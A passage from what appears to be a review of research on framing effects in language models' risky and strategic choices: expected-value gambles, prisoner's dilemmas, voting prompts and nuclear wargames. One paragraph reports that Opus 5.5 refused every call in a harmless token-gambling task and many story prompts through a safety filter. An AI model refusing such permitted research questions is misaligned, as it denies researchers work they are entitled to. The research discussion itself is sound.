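The repeated-runs column gives a standard deviation, and the other columns give the largest difference between versions. Mikaelson and colleagues label these figures "stability", but higher numbers mean that the answers varied more. They describe Opus 5 as "substantially more stable than the other models", when their table shows that it was the least stable. The zeros for added sentences do not prove that no sentence had any effect, because the calculation leaves out the most variable fifth of the results.

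Opus 5.5 refused too many calls to be compared in the same way. It refused every call when it played for tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no further use. It also refused 70% of calls in the AI stories and 33% in the human stories. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 calls on the same prompts.

The details don't support the paper's introduction, which treats these refusals as a more extreme form of risk aversion. Opus 5.5 refused the autonomy question in 89% of calls when the gamble came first, but in only 1% when the sure option came first. It also refused up to a third of calls for some bare gambles. The refusals came from a safety filter, with no reasons given, and blocking a question is not the same as choosing the sure option, so it was right to leave Opus 5.5 out of the comparison.

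### Caution at higher stakes

The baseline gambles had expected values of at most $200. Another experiment used gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, and the models chose between it and 41 sure amounts. The table shows roughly how much expected value each model would give up for certainty.

| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
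|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

At the highest stakes, GPT-5.6 would accept about $9.2 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, although the prompt stated the gamble's expected value of $10 million. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the expected value throughout.

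Only the numbers changed, so this is not a story effect. An extra $5 million is less useful to someone who already has $10 million, so some caution is reasonable. But diminishing usefulness alone doesn't imply that the percentage given up will grow. With the 1992 value curve, x^0.88, a chooser would give up about 1.6% at every level of stakes, because the curve scales all payoffs equally. People become more cautious in percentage terms as real stakes rise, and the models may have learned this pattern from human writing. Training them to be careful when more is at stake could also produce it.

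GPT-5.6's constant 9.5 tokens in the token game therefore doesn't show that it maximises expected value everywhere. The form of the question may also matter, because Gemini was already giving up about 5% at $10 here, while its baseline answers to small dollar gambles had shown only tie-breaking.

### Could the older models do the arithmetic?

The newer models might follow expected value more closely because they calculate it more often. To check this, Mikaelson and colleagues examined the models' written explanations in the 13 stories and in the token game played for money. They analysed all 13,538 replies that chose the option with the lower expected value, and a sample of those that chose the higher one. Two language models from other developers classified each reply without being shown which model had written it.

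Most of the older models could do the arithmetic. Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.6 stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies that went against it. Outside the GLM family, calculation errors accounted for at most 5% of any model's departures from expected value. More often, the models cited the story as a reason to go against expected value. Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 did this more often than their successors.

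The newer models also mentioned the story less when they did follow expected value. In all seven families, a larger share of these replies did not mention the story at all. The biggest increase was from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

Better calculation is also hardest to rule out for that pair. The gamble's expected value appeared in 54% of GPT-4o's replies and 94% of GPT-5.6's. The conclusion that newer models learned to act on the expected value, rather than to calculate it, is therefore better supported for Sonnet and Gemini than for GPT.

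Calculation did matter for older models when the question made it difficult. In the bare token gambles, early GPT models were closer to risk-neutral when they explained themselves before answering instead of answering at once, and when they saw all the sure amounts together. Older models therefore seem to have departed from expected value for two reasons. Some didn't calculate it when they had no room to do so, and others calculated it but then gave the story more weight.

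As in Payne's experiment, written explanations may not show the cause of a choice, so they are uncertain evidence for the second reason. Mikaelson and colleagues read the explanations in the final replies, not the models' separate reasoning. GPT-5.6 could have considered the pension or the drought before replying, decided that it didn't matter and written down only the sum. Its replies were also shorter than those of Opus 5, which left less room to mention the story. The choices are stronger evidence. In 20 of the 21 conditions, GPT-5.6 switched at nearly the same point with the story as without it.

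### An earlier trend in the opposite direction

A year and a half earlier, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) had suggested the opposite trend. The study gave classic psychology questions to twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. On questions about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered less rationally and more like people. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four.

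On questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability from evidence, more advanced Gemini models did better, as expected. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two questions out of ten, Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten.

The models' release dates explain part of the apparent conflict. The twelve models came out between 2022 and 2024. GPT-4o is one of the newer models in that study but one of the older ones in the Rethink Priorities comparison, so the two studies cover mostly successive periods. Human-like choices could have become more common until about 2024 and less common afterwards.

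The tasks differ too. One of the preference questions in a revised draft of *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) has two versions. In the first, the chooser has been given $1,000 and can either gain another $500 for certain or take a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, the chooser has been given $2,000 and can either lose $500 for certain or take a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

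| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First version | $1,000 + $500 = $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |
| Second version | $2,000 − $500 = $1,500 | $2,000 or $1,000 |

The final amounts are the same, so this is a framing effect in the strict sense. Like most people, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second, in 100 out of 100 answers. Llama 3 70B always took the sure option in both versions.

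Both options are worth $1,500 on average, so calculating expected value gives no reason to choose one over the other. In most of the questions that Mikaelson and colleagues asked, one option was better on average, so a model could choose by calculating. In that respect, their questions are more like the belief questions, on which newer models were already improving in 2024. Their questions also never described the same outcome as both a gain and a loss. So GPT-5.6 could follow expected value in nearly all of their stories and still change its answer between the two versions of this question.

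Bini and colleagues also define "rational" narrowly, counting only the choice of the sure option in both versions. They classify taking the gamble both times as "other", even though it is equally consistent and does not lower the expected value. The remaining preference questions cover topics that the newer study leaves out, including unknown probabilities and the choice between money now and money later. With only six questions, different answers to one or two can make a model look considerably more or less human.

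Bini and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models' preferences became more human-like because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Mikaelson and colleagues likewise don't know which part of training produced the later move towards expected value. The best-supported conclusion is only that, by 2026, several leading models usually followed the numbers when the odds were even and one option was clearly better on average.

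It isn't known whether this holds for the newest models, because no published study of risky choices seems to cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The newest models that Zhang and colleagues tested include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Chandramouli and Gernand ran their experiment in November 2026 but used older models. Extrapolating would be risky, given how differently Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 behaved.

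## Does the story also matter when another player is involved?

In most of the experiments so far, the models played against chance, and the prompt usually stated the odds. With another player, nobody can state the odds that a rival will back down or a partner will keep a promise. The model has to estimate them, often with only the cover story as evidence. The story can also suggest how much the other player's outcome should matter. Either influence can change the best move even when the stated payoffs stay the same.

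### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, used these payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 points each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 point each |

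Defecting earns you more in both columns. If they play only once, two players who each want as many points as possible will therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. They should defect in every story, whatever each expects the other to do.

A player who also cares about the other's points may do better by cooperating. Suppose the player values an outcome like this:

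value = own points + w × the other player's points

Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when w is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is better when w is above 1/4. A story about close friends could reasonably raise w above 2/3, while a story about rival companies could leave it near 0. A model that cooperates in the first story and defects in the second may therefore be pursuing the objective that each story implies, as a coach who only wants to win does in Payne's final.

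### Four games in five settings

In an early experiment, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) varied both the game and the setting. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 each played four games in five settings: a summit between heads of state, a meeting of chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends. Each model answered each of the 20 combinations 300 times.

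The games differ only in how four payoffs rank. R is the reward when both cooperate, P is the punishment when both defect, T is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is what that cooperator gets.

| Game | Ranking of payoffs | Best choice for a player who wants only points | GPT-4's usual choice, except between friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect | Defect |
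| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | The opposite of the other player's choice | Defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | The same as the other player's choice | Cooperate |
| Prisoner's delight | R > T > S > P | Cooperate | Cooperate |

GPT-4's choices depended mostly on the game, but it followed a crude rule. It tended to cooperate when mutual cooperation had the highest payoff and defect otherwise, which doesn't distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from snowdrift. When the players were friends, however, GPT-4 cooperated in all four games. It stressed the long-term relationship in its explanations, even though the prompt described the game differently.

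For GPT-3.5, the setting mattered more than the game, but neither predicted its choices well. The model often defected even in the prisoner's delight, where cooperating is better for both players. Lorè and Heydari scored how much each game and setting helped to predict the choices, and the scores add up to only about 0.05 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.88 for GPT-4. LLaMa-2 responded to both the game and the setting.

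### Stories with unstated payoffs

Lorè and Heydari put the payoffs in the prompt. Robinson and Burden wanted situations closer to those in which a model might be used, so they told Llama 3.3 to write stories that left out the payoff table. It wrote 100 stories for each combination of ten topics, three relationships (allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances) and two worlds (real or imaginary). Robinson and Burden then gave every story to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 twice, swapping the labels of the two options the second time.

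GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of its answers, with neutral acquaintances in 61% and with enemies in 44%. The topic also mattered, with Llama cooperating in 75% of answers about twenty-first-century world politics but in only 26% of answers about sport.

The most striking change came in stories about allies in fifth-century politics, where GPT-4o's cooperation rate was 0.98 in the real world and 0.37 in an imaginary one. The other two models showed similar drops. Across all topics and relationships, GPT-4o's average was 0.59 in both worlds, so imaginary worlds didn't lower its cooperation in general. The real-world stories had to use historical characters who could plausibly have interacted, so the two sets of stories may have differed in the choices they offered as well as in their setting.

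The relationship between the players could change w, but it is harder to see why the century or whether the world is real should. These differences look more like semantic associations, but the stories didn't reliably describe the same game. In one published example, the Eastern Roman and Sassanid empires have the same moderate growth whether both build up their armies or both invest in their economies. Arming is then the better choice whatever the other empire does.

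In another example, the prime ministers of New Zealand and Sweden decide whether to endorse a climate-friendly candidate in the US election. The story leaves out how much a prime minister gains by staying neutral while the other makes an endorsement. Readers who assume the gain is large will see a prisoner's dilemma, while those who assume it is small will see a stag hunt, where it is best to do the same as an ally. In a third story, lending on strict terms counts as cooperation between the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, so a model that prefers flexible loans would appear uncooperative.

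Unstated payoffs can't explain all of the variation in cooperation between stories. One of the examples stated the payoffs as "happiness" levels, and between 16.5% and 70.5% of explanations, depending on the model, mentioned the prisoner's dilemma or game theory. Robinson and Burden report that cooperation varied just as much among stories in which a model had recognised the dilemma. Recognising the structure didn't determine the choice, as with the older models that calculated an expected value and then went against it.

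### The same vote described in two ways

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, changed the wording while keeping the outcomes almost identical. In both of their prompts, people vote for option A or option B, with these results:

| Result of the vote | If you chose A | If you chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half choose B | You survive | You die |
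| More than half choose B | You survive | You survive |

The first prompt begins with the guarantee that anyone who chooses A will survive, then explains when someone who chooses B will die. The second describes the two possible majorities and says that if most people choose B, "everyone will survive". The prompts differ logically only if there is an exact tie, in which case the first implies that people who chose B would survive, while the second leaves the outcome open.

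The wording greatly affected most model families. Claude models chose B in 3 of 40 answers to the first prompt and 39 of 40 answers to the second. GPT models went from 2 of 99 to 67 of 100, and Llama models from 5 of 45 to all 45. Grok models changed least, from 14 of 40 to 21 of 40. Wang and Zhang report five trials per model and prompt, but the totals don't match their list of models (six Claude models would give 30 answers, not 40), so it is unclear which models these figures cover.

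Someone who cares only about surviving should choose A both times. If everybody chose A, nobody would die. Option B helps only the other people who choose B, so it makes sense for someone who expects many others to choose it and wants to protect them. That expectation can reasonably depend on the wording. If everyone reads a prompt that presents B as the way for all of them to survive, more people will probably choose it, which also makes choosing it less dangerous.

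Two descriptions can therefore be logically equivalent and still give different evidence about what other players will do. This resembles the information leakage Sher and McKenzie described, but here the information is about the other voters rather than the speaker. The experiment can't show whether any model reasoned this way, because the models had to answer with a single letter. Asking each model to predict the vote before choosing would help test this.

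Wang and Zhang also conclude that framing effects are larger when models can't communicate, because the models then depend more on the prompt. But none of their conditions allowed communication, so they had nothing to compare these models with.

### One story with larger and smaller numbers

The opposite test keeps the story and changes the numbers in a way that shouldn't matter. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) has two copies of a model play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma told as a criminal interrogation. Each player's goal is to keep its total penalty low. Each gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets 10.

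The experimenters multiplied all these penalties by one of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000. This is like switching from euros to cents, so a player who cares only about the penalties should keep the same strategy. The table shows the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten multipliers.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
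| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Every model's rate varied by more than chance would explain. Most of the large changes occurred at or below the original size. The rates also moved in different directions for different models, so averaging across models cancels out much of the effect.

The story could still play a part, because its other elements, such as loyalty to a partner, don't grow with the penalties. Suppose a player values loyalty at 5 penalty points. In a single round at the original size, defecting saves 2 or 4 points, so the player stays loyal. With penalties a thousand times larger, defecting saves 2,000 or 4,000 points, so the player defects. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Nano instead cooperated more as the penalties grew, so a fixed value on loyalty doesn't explain their behaviour. Han and colleagues suggest other possible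 causes, including the way models represent numbers below 1, but their design can't separate them.

Each prompt also told the model that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative, as one would expect, but Qwen and Grok never did. With the smallest penalties, Qwen cooperated 91 percentage points less often when told it was cooperative. An effect that large suggests that Qwen may have followed the instruction but confused the two options, since the prompt called them only "Option A" and "Option B". Han and colleagues checked that the payoffs were recorded correctly, but that doesn't show that the models understood them.

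The game appeared in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and each model was about twice as sensitive to the size of the penalties in some languages as in others. The wording of the prompts may explain this difference, rather than the language itself. The Arabic and Chinese prompts stated penalties but asked the model to maximise a reward, which could lead it to pick the larger numbers.

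### From single crises to nuclear games

The models almost never escalated in Payne's single crises, but models have escalated in simulations with an opponent. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) describes an earlier wargame in which all five models showed some form of escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers and reported tactical nuclear use in 95% of 21 games.

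In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the value the game gave each action. These values included 0 for returning to the starting positions, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for full-scale nuclear war. The side whose action had the higher value generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

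The 95% figure may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon, because Payne counts every action valued at 450 or more as tactical use, and two of those actions, at 850 and 950, are threats. Random accidents, which occurred in 86% of games, also replaced some chosen actions with more extreme ones. They caused two of the three cases of full-scale nuclear war, and Gemini chose the third. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the same percentage to signalling. Both sides did signal nuclear intentions in 95% of games, so the two figures happen to coincide.

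Even with these qualifications, the models took far more extreme actions than in the single crises. A change of models is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Claude Sonnet 4 is from the same generation as the Claude 4 that Payne tested earlier, and it made a move valued at 450 or more in 86% of its games.

The payoffs are a better explanation than the story. In the single crises, the options had equal payoffs, so even slight concern about casualties favoured a settlement. In the nuclear games, a player could lose territory by showing restraint, and casualties didn't count towards victory. A model could learn this from earlier turns, because it saw each side's actions and their results.

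The stories also discouraged concessions. In one, three allies would reconsider their security commitments if the model backed down. In another, an enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and success required "decisive nuclear action". No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, but the prompts had given them strong reasons not to.

In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 reached the 450 threshold in one game out of six and lost all four matches against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached the threshold in all eight and won six. Payne attributes this difference to "temporal framing", but the deadline also changed the rules. When time ran out, the side with more territory won, so a side that was behind could no longer wait for a better opportunity. Payne also acknowledges that the deadline games had different stories from the open-ended ones. The change in GPT-5.2's behavior is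 therefore not strictly a framing effect, and may partly have been a sensible response to the rules.

The same military text didn't always lead to escalation either. In the story about the watching allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Claude and Gemini, given the same story, escalated to threats against major cities in a 16-turn game. The opponent and the model's own tendencies evidently mattered as well as the setting.

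### Objectives or training text?

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own goals. They avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again found ways out of the crisis, but without demonstrations. In the third, Red also had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game led to nuclear strikes.

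| Experiment | Possible moves | What the model could gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne's single crises | Three options | The same average points from each option | Almost no escalation in English |
| Payne's nuclear games | 30 options | Territory, usually for the side that escalated further | Actions at or above the 450 threshold in 95% of games |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | Freeform | Goals that the models set themselves | No war |
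| League and Dawson, third version | Freeform | A settlement on Red's terms | Nuclear strikes |

The single crises and the first two versions of this wargame are enough to reject the idea that military language alone makes models take extreme risks. The third version suggests that the objective matters a great deal. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't yet distinguish between the possible explanations. Unlike Payne's wargame, theirs let the models invent their own moves, which may have made compromise easier.

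Another possible explanation is the text that models learn from. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that writing about nuclear strategy concentrates on threats, resolve and deterrence, and covers much less about how to de-escalate or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record could therefore learn that leaders in a crisis usually escalate. Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible but haven't tested it.

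Semantic association of this kind does seem to occur in wargames. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that chose moves based on their consequences should sometimes have chosen not to invade.

The training-text explanation alone does not easily explain the cases in which models settled a military crisis peacefully. It works better when combined with the objective. When a model has to win, its strategies may come largely from its training texts, which contain many threats and few concessions.

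League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying whether the model has a set goal and whether it picks from a menu. That would test their explanation, but every run would still be about a military crisis. To test the influence of military texts, an experimenter could turn the nuclear game into a price war between two companies, with the same rules, objective and hidden values. If the models still choose the most extreme actions, the escalation doesn't depend on texts about nuclear strategy. If they compromise, the setting matters even when the payoffs reward escalation.

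## Are the effects learned from human writing?

Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text in huge collections of human writing. In that writing, losing teams send all their players forward to attack, people in shrinking industries look for steady jobs, and diplomats negotiate. According to the association explanation, a model given one of these roles picks whatever usually comes next in such stories, without calculating what the choice would achieve.

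The rival explanation, that models pursue implied objectives, needs human writing too. A model has nowhere else to learn that coaches want titles or that wars kill people. The disagreement is therefore about what the model took from the writing:

association: words of the story → typical choice

implied objective: words of the story → goal → choice that best serves the goal

Both routes often end in the same choice, but the association explanation does make predictions that could fail.

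If models learned these effects from human writing, then across many subjects, the stories that most increase people's risk-taking, compared with the same gamble without a story, should also most increase a model's. The effects should also appear in a base model, which has been trained to predict text but has not yet had the further training (post-training) that turns it into an assistant. And rewording a story should change a model's choices even if the characters' goals stay the same.

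Only the prediction about rewording clearly favours association over implied objectives. If people and models reasoned alike about the same goals, m and h would also agree. A base model could have learned that kind of reasoning from text.

### What people do when the story changes

Decision theory reduces a choice to its outcomes and their probabilities. In *Islanders and hostages*, Wagenaar, Keren and Lichtenstein (1997, first published 1988) call this payoff structure the "deep structure" and distinguish it from the surface story. Their experiment, as described by Tada and Weber (1998) in *Representing Psychological Dimensions of Decisions*, put several cover stories around versions of the disease problem. Some participants decided as a public health officer and others as one of the islanders at risk. The potential victims were islanders facing a disease in some stories and children held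 hostage by terrorists in others. Both changes had a large effect on people's choices, but adding pictures had none.

So people don't follow the payoff structure alone either. But both changes altered more than the wording. An islander decides about their own survival, while an officer is responsible for other people's. Terrorists can learn from how a government responds, which a virus can't. The deep structure stays the same only for someone who cares only about the number of deaths, so this experiment has the same ambiguity as Payne's. Wagenaar and colleagues suggested that the stories worked like gain-loss wording. Tada and Weber add the possibility that different topics lead people to think in different ways.

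Tada and Weber also asked 78 students to sort cards describing 50 everyday decisions into groups of similar ones. The groups were study and work, relationships, spending, and a mixture of unreflective and value-laden choices. "Career decision" therefore seems to be a category that people use, although the decisions' importance and complexity also affected the sorting. The study didn't measure whether people take different risks in each group.

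*The effect of domain and framing on elicited risk aversion* (Espinosa and Ezquerra, 2022) offers a cleaner comparison because it varied the reward (money or grades) separately from the story (a lottery or an exam). Changing the reward made no difference to risk aversion, but people were less risk-averse when the task was described as an exam. Although the payoffs did not change with the story, the exam could have reminded people of the familiar advice to guess rather than leave a blank (an association) or given them the goal of getting a high mark (an implied objective).

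Hermanns and Kokot (2023), in *Contextual framing effects on risk aversion*, used a task about a hidden bomb. In the usual version of this task, there are 100 boxes and one contains the bomb. The player decides how many boxes to collect and earns a fixed amount for each, but gets nothing if the bomb is among them. With k boxes, the expected value is:

k × (100 − k) / 100

A risk-neutral player collects 50 boxes, for an expected value of 25. According to Payne, people in seven European countries were more risk-averse when an equivalent task was about health. Someone who stops at 40 boxes still has an expected value of 24, so a story can move the choice by ten boxes while lowering the expected payoff by only 4%. In Payne's tied gamble, such a shift doesn't change the expected payoff.

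The smallest change of wording was in *The Name of the Game* (2004), in which American students and Israeli pilots and flight instructors played a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". The name affected cooperation, both in the first round and overall, far more than people who tried to predict the players' behaviour had expected. Players' reputations didn't predict who cooperated.

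A two-word title can't change the payoffs, and it is hard to see how it could give the players a new goal, but it can change what each player expects of the other. In a repeated game, a player may do better by cooperating with someone who is likely to cooperate in return, and the title "Community Game" gives each player a reason to expect that. Wang and Zhang's voting prompts raised the same problem for language models.

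People also treat choices as messages. A friend who helps someone move house may be happy with no payment but insulted by $5. In *The semantic side of decision making*, Medin, Schwartz and colleagues (1999) studied compensation, donation and exchange, and found that judgments depended on the relationship between the people and on what each option would mean. More was not always better, and one good often couldn't replace another. A points scale leaves out these relationships and meanings. If a settlement at the border means "we gave in", a leader has a reason to avoid it whatever its value in territory.

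Some of the framing effect in humans probably comes from association. The review *Understanding Risky Behavior* reports that people's risk preferences change with how easily the content of a decision comes to mind, for instance because they vividly remember similar events. A model trained on human writing could therefore learn people's associations, their reasoning about goals, or both.

### Would people reverse in the career story?

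None of these experiments tests Payne's oddest result, in which the models took the guaranteed job 46 percentage points more often in a declining industry than in a promising one. The human studies changed the subject, the role or the name of a game, but they didn't compare a bad job market with a good one. Tada and Weber mention that the effectiveness of gain and loss wording can change, but that finding comes from a review of health decisions, where it depended on whether the aim was to prevent, detect or recover from an illness. The review supports the general idea that a framing effect can vary with the subject, but it didn't cover careers.

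The obvious test is to give Payne's prompts to people. If people also took the safe job during layoffs, the test would not show whether the models had copied them or reasoned their way to the same sensible answer. If people instead gambled on the startup, as prospect theory predicts, the models could hardly have learned their caution by copying typical choices. They might still have learned it from career advice, which is about what people should do and may not match what they actually do.

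### Recalling a problem or generalising from many

What a model learns from human writing can be more or less general. It might have memorized a particular published problem and its usual answer, or a textbook rule such as "people gamble when they are losing". Or it might have learned how people tend to behave in many kinds of situation, which it could apply to a text that wasn't in its training data.

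Payne wrote new scenarios with three options instead of two so that the models could not recall a published problem, and argues that the results vary too much to come from a single memorised rule. The merger scenario adds to this argument, because no model demanded premium terms in 250 answers, even when the company was losing market share.

However, Payne's results make only the simplest version of recall unlikely, in which the model relies on a single memorised rule. They don't rule out several such rules. Sports writing includes the advice to take chances when a team is far behind, and career guides include the advice not to leave a job without another one lined up. A model that had stored both would produce opposite effects in the final and the career story. With enough rules, each covering a small area, recall would be hard to distinguish from what Payne means by learned patterns of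 language.

In the symbolic test, o3 once labelled the value function "prospect-theory", so it had apparently identified the kind of experiment. It still called the options equal, as its instructions required.

Famous problems are where recall is most likely. Jev's opposite responses to the classic disease problem and an edited one are a warning, and Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, provide another. They gave 28 models the St. Petersburg game, a classic puzzle in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected value is:

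½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + … = ∞

People nevertheless offer only a small amount to play, and so did most of the models. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 models named a finite price, with a median of $10.

Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces the expected value to $21. A cautious person should offer the same amount as before or slightly less, since the shorter game never pays more than the full one and occasionally pays less. But 26 of the 28 models offered its expected value. Since the median offer for the full game was $10, at least 11 models must have offered about twice as much, or more, for the shorter one.

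No consistent attitude to risk produces that pattern. The models seem to have answered in two separate ways, giving a modest amount for the well-known puzzle and calculating the answer once the sum was finite. Huang and colleagues suggest that the modest amount may come from a learned convention about what a reasonable answer looks like. The models could also be recalling accounts of the puzzle, which nearly always mention that people won't pay much.

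Recall of the published disease problem could also explain why the effect remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o for the outbreak story. This objection applies less to Payne's scenarios because they are new.

### Do the models copy the human pattern?

Huang and colleagues also come closest to checking whether models change their choices in the same direction as people when the situation changes. In one set of prompts, the player was a sorter of agricultural products, a registered nurse or a computer systems manager in Washington. Average pay for these jobs is about $37,000, $119,000 and $235,000, but the prompts didn't state it. If models associate occupations with spending habits, their bids should rise from the sorter to the nurse to the manager.

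Only 4 of the 28 models showed a steady, limited rise at a temperature of 0, and 6 did at 0.7. Most of the others gave the same bid for all three or changed it in no sensible order. When the prompt instead stated the player's wealth as a number, $100 or $10,000, Huang and colleagues classified 13 of the 28 models as offering nearly all of it, which few people would do for a game that usually pays $2 or $4.

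These results count against the idea that models automatically copy what people would do in a role. But a one-line mention of an occupation provides much less of a story than a final or a border crisis, and most of the models had to answer with a single number and no extended reasoning. The comparison with humans is also indirect, because Huang and colleagues took the expected human pattern from earlier research and didn't give people the same prompts.

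Across the 28 models and four kinds of change to the game, 13 of 112 response patterns were human-like. Adding the sentence "Imagine you are a human" raised that to 27, though most patterns (73 of 112) stayed the same. A model can evidently learn from text how people behave without behaving that way by default, so finding a pattern in the training data doesn't establish that it drives the model's choices.

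### The same border dispute in French

Of the scenarios in the experiment, Payne's French one comes closest to changing only the words. It closely translates the English border dispute, with the same threat, options and points. The framing effect was smaller in French in all five models. This is a larger change than the dozen French answers that escalated, which Payne emphasizes.

| Model | Framing effect in English | Framing effect in French |
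|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.43 | +0.12 |
| o3 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.24 | −0.16 |
| Claude 4 | +0.64 | +0.40 |
| Claude 4 with thinking | +0.56 | +0.45 |

With 25 answers per version, chance could explain any one of these differences, but it is less likely to explain five in the same direction. Nearly all of the change came from the gain version, in which State A had an opportunity to improve its position. The models negotiated in 67.5% of English answers to that version but only 40.0% of French ones. When State A's territory was under threat, they negotiated in about 25% of answers in both languages.

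The models being worse at French doesn't explain this well. If they had answered more randomly in French, each option's share would have moved towards one third. The proportional military response already had a 32.5% share in the English gain version, so its share would have barely changed. Instead, it rose to 56.7% in French.

So the language itself seems to have influenced the choice, as the association explanation predicts. Payne suspects the cause is a difference in how French texts present the use of force. Another possible cause is the translation of the option names. ESCALATE became "ESCALADER", which ordinarily means to climb something, such as a wall. It doesn't carry the same warning as the English word, which often appears in writing about wars that got out of hand. MATCH became "ÉGALER", which means "to equal" and may sound milder than answering one force with another. If the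 names caused the change, the association is with a few words rather than with French political culture.

An experimenter could tell these apart by replacing the names with neutral letters in both languages and by using several independent translations.

### Before and after assistant training

The largest comparison of base models with their post-trained versions is by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. The models, from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, had to predict what each participant did next. Their score for each response was:

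−ln(probability the model gave to the response the person actually made)

Lower scores are better. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557, which corresponds to giving each actual response a probability of about 21%.

Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, increased the error by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and training for reasoning increased it by 0.14. These differences are small but have grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Meanwhile, the base models became better at predicting people.

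This is good evidence that human-like behaviour comes from the text and that post-training removes some of it. It also fits the finding that several leading models of 2026 respond less to stories than their predecessors. Post-trained models tend to put more probability on a single answer, which would lower their scores on noisy human behaviour, but Binz and colleagues found that this couldn't be the only cause of the lower scores.

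The gap was widest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Reasoning problems closely parallel cover stories, because the same form of argument can have different contents. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, but many people accept it because its conclusion is true. They see the flaw at once in "All dogs have four legs, and cats have four legs, so cats are dogs", which has the same form. A model that had learned what people usually conclude would make the same mistake about roses, whereas one that had learned to judge arguments by their form would reject both. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture such human shortcuts and that training for correct answers overwrites them. But their figures cover reasoning experiments as a group, so they don't isolate the effect of believable conclusions.

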